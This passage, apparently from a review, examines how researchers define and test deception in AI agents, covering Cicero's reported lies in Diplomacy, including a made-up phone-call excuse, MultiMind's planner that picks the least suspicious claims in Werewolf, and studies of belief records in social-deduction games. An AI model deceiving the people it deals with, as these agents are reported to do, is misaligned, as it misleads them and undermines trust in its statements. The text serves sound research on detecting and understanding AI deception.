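The 2023 paper applies its definitions to a war game. An army is strong with a probability of 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army knows which it is, but the enemy does not. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 more for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army's options are then:

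| Weak army's choice | Enemy's response | Army's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Does not attack | 2 |
| Retreat | Attacks | 1 |
| Retreat, if this were guaranteed to prevent an attack | Does not attack | 3 |

The last row shows that a weak army would rather retreat if retreating also prevented an attack, so it defends with the intention of preventing the attack. The enemy behaves as it would if it knew that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known that the army was weak, so by the definition it believes that the army is strong. When the army is weak, this belief is false and the army does not share it, so the army has deceived the enemy.

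Such definitions suit trained networks because a researcher can often create the alternative situations by editing a prompt. Ward and colleagues used their definition to infer language models' intentions from behaviour. They point out that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning, so those frameworks help little in assessing a system whose intentions nobody wrote down.

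The main objection, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. In their own example, a weak army can see that it is weak, but it defends whether it is weak or strong. Since it would not have acted differently had it known that it was strong, it does not believe that it is weak under their definition. In the terms used for the car dealer, the army is bullshitting, although anyone who could inspect its beliefs would say that it is knowingly creating a false impression. A deceiver tries to conceal what it knows, and the better it does this, the less its behaviour reveals its beliefs. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving the army a choice that the enemy cannot see, but only if the army does not suspect a test.

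It is also doubtful that the enemy fully believes the army is strong. Weak and strong armies both defend, so the enemy learns nothing from seeing the army defend and should still think there is a 10% chance that the army is weak. It holds back because the odds favour doing so. Treating the enemy as certain that the army is strong makes a calculated risk look like a mistake. Ward and colleagues accept that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may be less precise than one that comes in degrees.

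Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test for intention agrees with their definition in terms of the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but the proof also requires the agent to be *robustly optimal*, meaning roughly that it responds in the best way when its situation changes. Trained networks often do not respond this way. Suppose a language model falsely tells a buyer that a car is safe, and keeps saying so when a researcher guarantees that the buyer will buy it anyway. The model may never have been trying to make a sale, or it may have been trying and failed to notice that the lie was no longer necessary.

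## Language models given explicit beliefs, plans and models of others

It is easier to tell whether a language model was trying to make a sale if a separate program first chose the model's aim and recorded it. In 2022, Meta built Cicero roughly this way to play the board game Diplomacy. A planner chose the moves and a language model wrote messages to suit them, so Cicero, like a BDI agent, had stored intentions that a person could read.

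### Cicero's promises

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Before Cicero sent a message, its planner predicted what the other players would do. It then chose the moves Cicero intended to make and the moves Cicero would try to get the recipient to make. The language model received both sets of moves, along with the board and the conversation so far, and wrote a message to match the moves. For example, if the plan was for Cicero, playing France, to stay out of the English Channel and for England to attack Norway, the message might propose that bargain.

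Meta's researchers expected Cicero to be honest because its promises about its moves would describe moves it really planned. FIPA's standard has a similar requirement for any agent that accepts a proposal. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Meta's researchers also excluded deceptive messages from the training data.

Cicero could still mislead people, because its planner could choose different moves after it had sent a promise, and a filter held back messages that would have revealed hostile plans. Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Cicero researcher Noam Brown as saying that the team filtered out the most extreme forms of deception but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

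Meta AI attributes Cicero's strength as a player partly to its "use of honesty", and the researchers described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

In their survey *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues disputed the claim and gave examples missing from Meta's paper. As France, Cicero conspired with Germany to trick England. It convinced England that France was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it promised an alliance and then attacked Russia. In a third, after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

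The attack on Russia is the weakest of these examples of deception, because Cicero may have planned to keep its promise at the time. The England example is stronger, because Cicero had already agreed on the trick with Germany. A log of the planned moves behind each message could show whether Cicero meant to deceive. If Cicero was already planning the attack when it reassured England, the language model wrote something that contradicted its instructions.

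The planner chose only moves on the board, so no plan could explain the excuse about the phone call. The model had learned to write from human players, who make such excuses. This lie did little harm, but it shows that controlling what a model writes about its plans does not control what it writes about anything else.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls Cicero's classification as deceptive "unambiguous" under Ward and colleagues' definition, because of what Cicero led players to accept. But the definition also requires the agent to intend to cause the false belief, which is harder to establish for the attack on Russia.

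Park later told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, which reports on two dozen further games between Cicero and humans, suggests that this is an exaggeration. Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but struggled with deception and persuasion. Meta's description fairly represents what the researchers tried to build, but Cicero misled people more often than their paper indicated.

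### Searching for the least suspicious statement

Cicero's planner chose moves, and the messages had to fit them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, built an agent whose planner chooses what to claim. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a five-player game with a single vote, which the werewolf wins if it is not among the players with the most votes. The agent prepares each statement in four stages:

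1. A language model reduces what each player has said to simple claims, such as "player 2 suspects player 4".
2. A small neural network estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player of being the werewolf.
3. A planner searches for up to three claims that would make the others suspect the agent least.
4. A language model turns those claims into ordinary speech.

If $B[j,i]$ is the estimated probability that player $j$ thinks agent $i$ is the werewolf, the planner tries to minimise

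$$\sum_{j \neq i} B[j,i]$$

At each step, the agent can stop or choose one of 35 claims, which are seven possible statements about each of the five players. It runs 500 trials, concentrating on the openings that have worked best so far. The programmers of the 2019 car dealer had to write down how the buyer reasoned, but the researchers trained this agent's model on 5,000 simulated games in which they asked every player, after each speech, whom that player suspected. Zhang and colleagues call this second-order theory of mind, though it is level one on the scale used for Dias and colleagues' werewolves.

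The sum has no term for whether a claim is true or whether the agent is the werewolf. An innocent villager therefore chooses its claims the same way the werewolf does, so the search resembles bullshitting more than lying. The sum is also a strange objective for a villager, who needs to find the werewolf as well as avoid suspicion.

In 400 games among mixed agents, MultiMind won 70.9% of its 86 games as the werewolf. An agent that prompted a language model with only what it had observed won 58.2% of its 79 games. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. The best of the other agents won 67.1%, so the evidence that MultiMind is a better werewolf is fairly weak. MultiMind received the fewest votes in that role, 1.05 per game compared with 1.29 for the prompted agent.

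A further test suggests that the main benefit of the separate belief model is speed. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which estimated the players' suspicions directly. With 200 trials per statement, that version won 53% of its games and the original won 51%, but the new version took 634 seconds to plan a statement, compared with 4.4 seconds for the original. The original was fast enough to run 500 trials per statement, which raised its win rate to 66%.

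These tests did not check whether the final speech matched the chosen claims. The language model could add or soften an accusation without the change appearing in the plan. The researchers could easily measure such mismatches by running the agent's own statements through the stage it already uses to reduce speech to simple claims.

### Tracking beliefs in *Among Us*

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a written record of beliefs. They recreated the game *Among Us* in Minecraft, with two imposters who try to kill six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates win by completing tasks or by voting out the imposters at meetings.

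The researchers could switch parts of each agent on or off. With belief tracking, a separate language model updated a written belief about every player at each step. Without it, the agent kept a plain list of recent events. The researchers could also have the agent write a long-term strategy or make each decision as it arose. In every version, a language model generated the agent's statements at meetings from whatever record it had. Unlike MultiMind's planner, the agents had no procedure for comparing possible lies.

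In 192 games, imposters tended to do better with the plain list than with belief tracking, though the difference was not statistically significant. Imposters with a long-term strategy won 9.4 percentage points more often than those without. Ahn and colleagues call this marginally significant (p ≈ 0.096), but they seem to have used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.19. Imposters with a strategy also told more lies at meetings, such as false claims to have seen something, so written plans may affect how much an agent lies even if they do not help it win.

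Win rates are a poor measure of how well imposters lie in this game. The crewmates won 105 times, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the imposters, so an unconvincing liar could survive most meetings. The behaviour most closely associated with winning was killing when nobody was watching, which is unsurprising because imposters win by killing crewmates.

In *AVCORP* (2026), an investigator playing a simplified version of the hidden-role game Avalon records whom it suspects, how strongly, and what it thinks the suspect expects. For example, it might infer that a suspect is being vague in the hope of delaying an accusation. GRAIL, the Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), uses a probabilistic program outside the language model to infer players' roles. GRAIL won 67% of its games against novice human players.

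Detecting lies in these games is hard. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) summarises results from WOLF, a study in which language models played Werewolf. The werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. When other players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only about 52%. These figures depend on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest, so a werewolf that misreported a lie would distort them.

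### Language models inside a BDI cycle

Other researchers keep the BDI cycle and use a language model for some of its steps. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two such systems. In NatBDI, beliefs and plans are ordinary sentences, and the agent uses a neural network to infer whether a plan's context follows from its beliefs. ChatBDI builds on Jason and uses a language model to update beliefs and select intentions.

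This makes the agent more flexible but its reasoning less certain. A Jason dealer can use a plan for safety-conscious buyers only if it can derive that the buyer cares about safety, while a NatBDI dealer might accept "she asked about airbags" as a close enough match. A person could still read the NatBDI dealer's belief base but could no longer tell from it alone which plan the dealer would choose.

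*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the language model propose beliefs and draft plans, but using explicit rules to decide which of them the agent adopts and when it drops them. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar approach to an agent's beliefs about other people. A language model would propose what someone believes, and a structured record would keep the evidence for it and how uncertain it is. They warn that these proposals would still need checking, and that formal guarantees can fail when a system misinterprets language.

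Such rules work best when the dangerous step is an action the program can block, such as a payment. Deception is harder to block because the message itself causes the harm. A rule could reject the intention to sell an unsafe car, but a model pursuing the approved intention of answering the buyer's questions could still mislead the buyer by mentioning only the new brakes.

### Taking the record away

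The most informative test of whether agents use a written record comes from Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Their agents play a nine-player version of Werewolf with three werewolves. A program outside the language model stores each agent's probabilities for the role of every other player. After an event such as an accusation, it updates them by

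$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{old}}) + w \times d \times c$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(b)$ is $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, $w$ is the weight of that kind of evidence, $d$ is its direction and $c$ is the credibility of its source. Suppose an agent gives Ben a 30% chance of being a werewolf and hears an accusation with $w$ and $d$ both equal to 1. Before any rescaling, the probability rises to 49% if the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but only to 34% if it is 0.2.

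The program adds a summary, such as a list of top suspects, to the language model's prompt. The model then generates the player's statements and actions, so the summary can influence a werewolf's lie but does not determine it. The researchers varied which players received the summary.

| Who receives the record | Games | Good side wins | Actions that match the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
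| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 21% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9% |

The record clearly changed the games, but there is no sign that it made werewolves better at deceiving. They won 79.5% of games without it and 68.7% when only they had it. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the good side gained more when the werewolves had the record than when the good side had it, but that difference could easily be chance.

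Werewolves know their teammates, so a werewolf's top suspect is usually another werewolf, whom it has good reason not to vote for. The low match of 21% therefore does not show that agents ignored the record. The 37% match for the good side is a better guide. Most of that side's actions still did not match the top suspect, though an agent might also use the rest of the list.

The best evidence that the record's content mattered comes from the witch, who can poison one player. Without the record, witches poisoned 22 players on their own side and seven werewolves. When every player had the record, witches poisoned four on their own side and again seven werewolves. If the record had only made witches more cautious, they should have poisoned fewer werewolves too. These numbers are small, however.

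Gao and colleagues also told agents more forcefully to follow the record. The share of actions that matched the record rose only from 25% to 28%. The good side won slightly less often, but with 80 games per version, the drop could be due to chance. Ignoring the instruction may be sensible when the top suspect is barely more suspicious than the next.

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) found, by contrast, that werewolves did best when they combined written estimates of the other players' roles with a changing strategy, while villagers did worse when they used the estimates. The study included only 30 games per setting, and the estimates were often wrong. Werewolves also already know who the other werewolves are, so knowing who is probably the seer, the player who can check others' roles, may help them more than a list of suspected werewolves.

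Removing the record of beliefs cannot show whether agents responded to its content or just to having a list of suspects in the prompt. Gao and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a test that shuffles the beliefs, which would keep the list but make it useless.

### Changing what the agent has written

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the chain of thought of gpt-oss-20b while it performed a task that required it to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They took the model's reasoning from one situation and inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move.

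Okcu and colleagues could change the model's choice by adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the model's activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size.

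This is good evidence that written reasoning can cause an action. But the added sentence named a move, so it was closer to an edited intention than to an edited belief. The evidence about beliefs is weaker. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but its answers about the grid changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 cases. The preference usually settled a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words) before the text announced a decision, so someone reading the reasoning as it appeared would have learned of the intention late.

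The grid contained nobody to deceive, and researchers do not appear to have yet edited a language-model deceiver's beliefs about its hearer to see whether the lie changes. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Suppose a werewolf's record states that Ann suspects Ben, and the werewolf supports her by accusing him. A researcher could replace Ben's name with Cal's in the record and leave the conversation unchanged. If the werewolf uses the record, it should now tend to accuse Cal. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a similar design in a game about trust, giving agents either their own stated beliefs or altered ones.

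A record of beliefs can guide what an agent does only if it is part of the agent. *Confident at the moment of action* describes MafiaScope, which queries agents about their beliefs after every public statement in the game Mafia. It puts the questions to a copy of the conversation to avoid disturbing the game, so the answers can't influence what the agents do next.

Even if the werewolf switched its accusation to Cal, the record would explain only whom the werewolf accused. The werewolf might also support the accusation by claiming to have seen Cal near the victim's house. Like Cicero's phone call, that detail could come from the language model alone.
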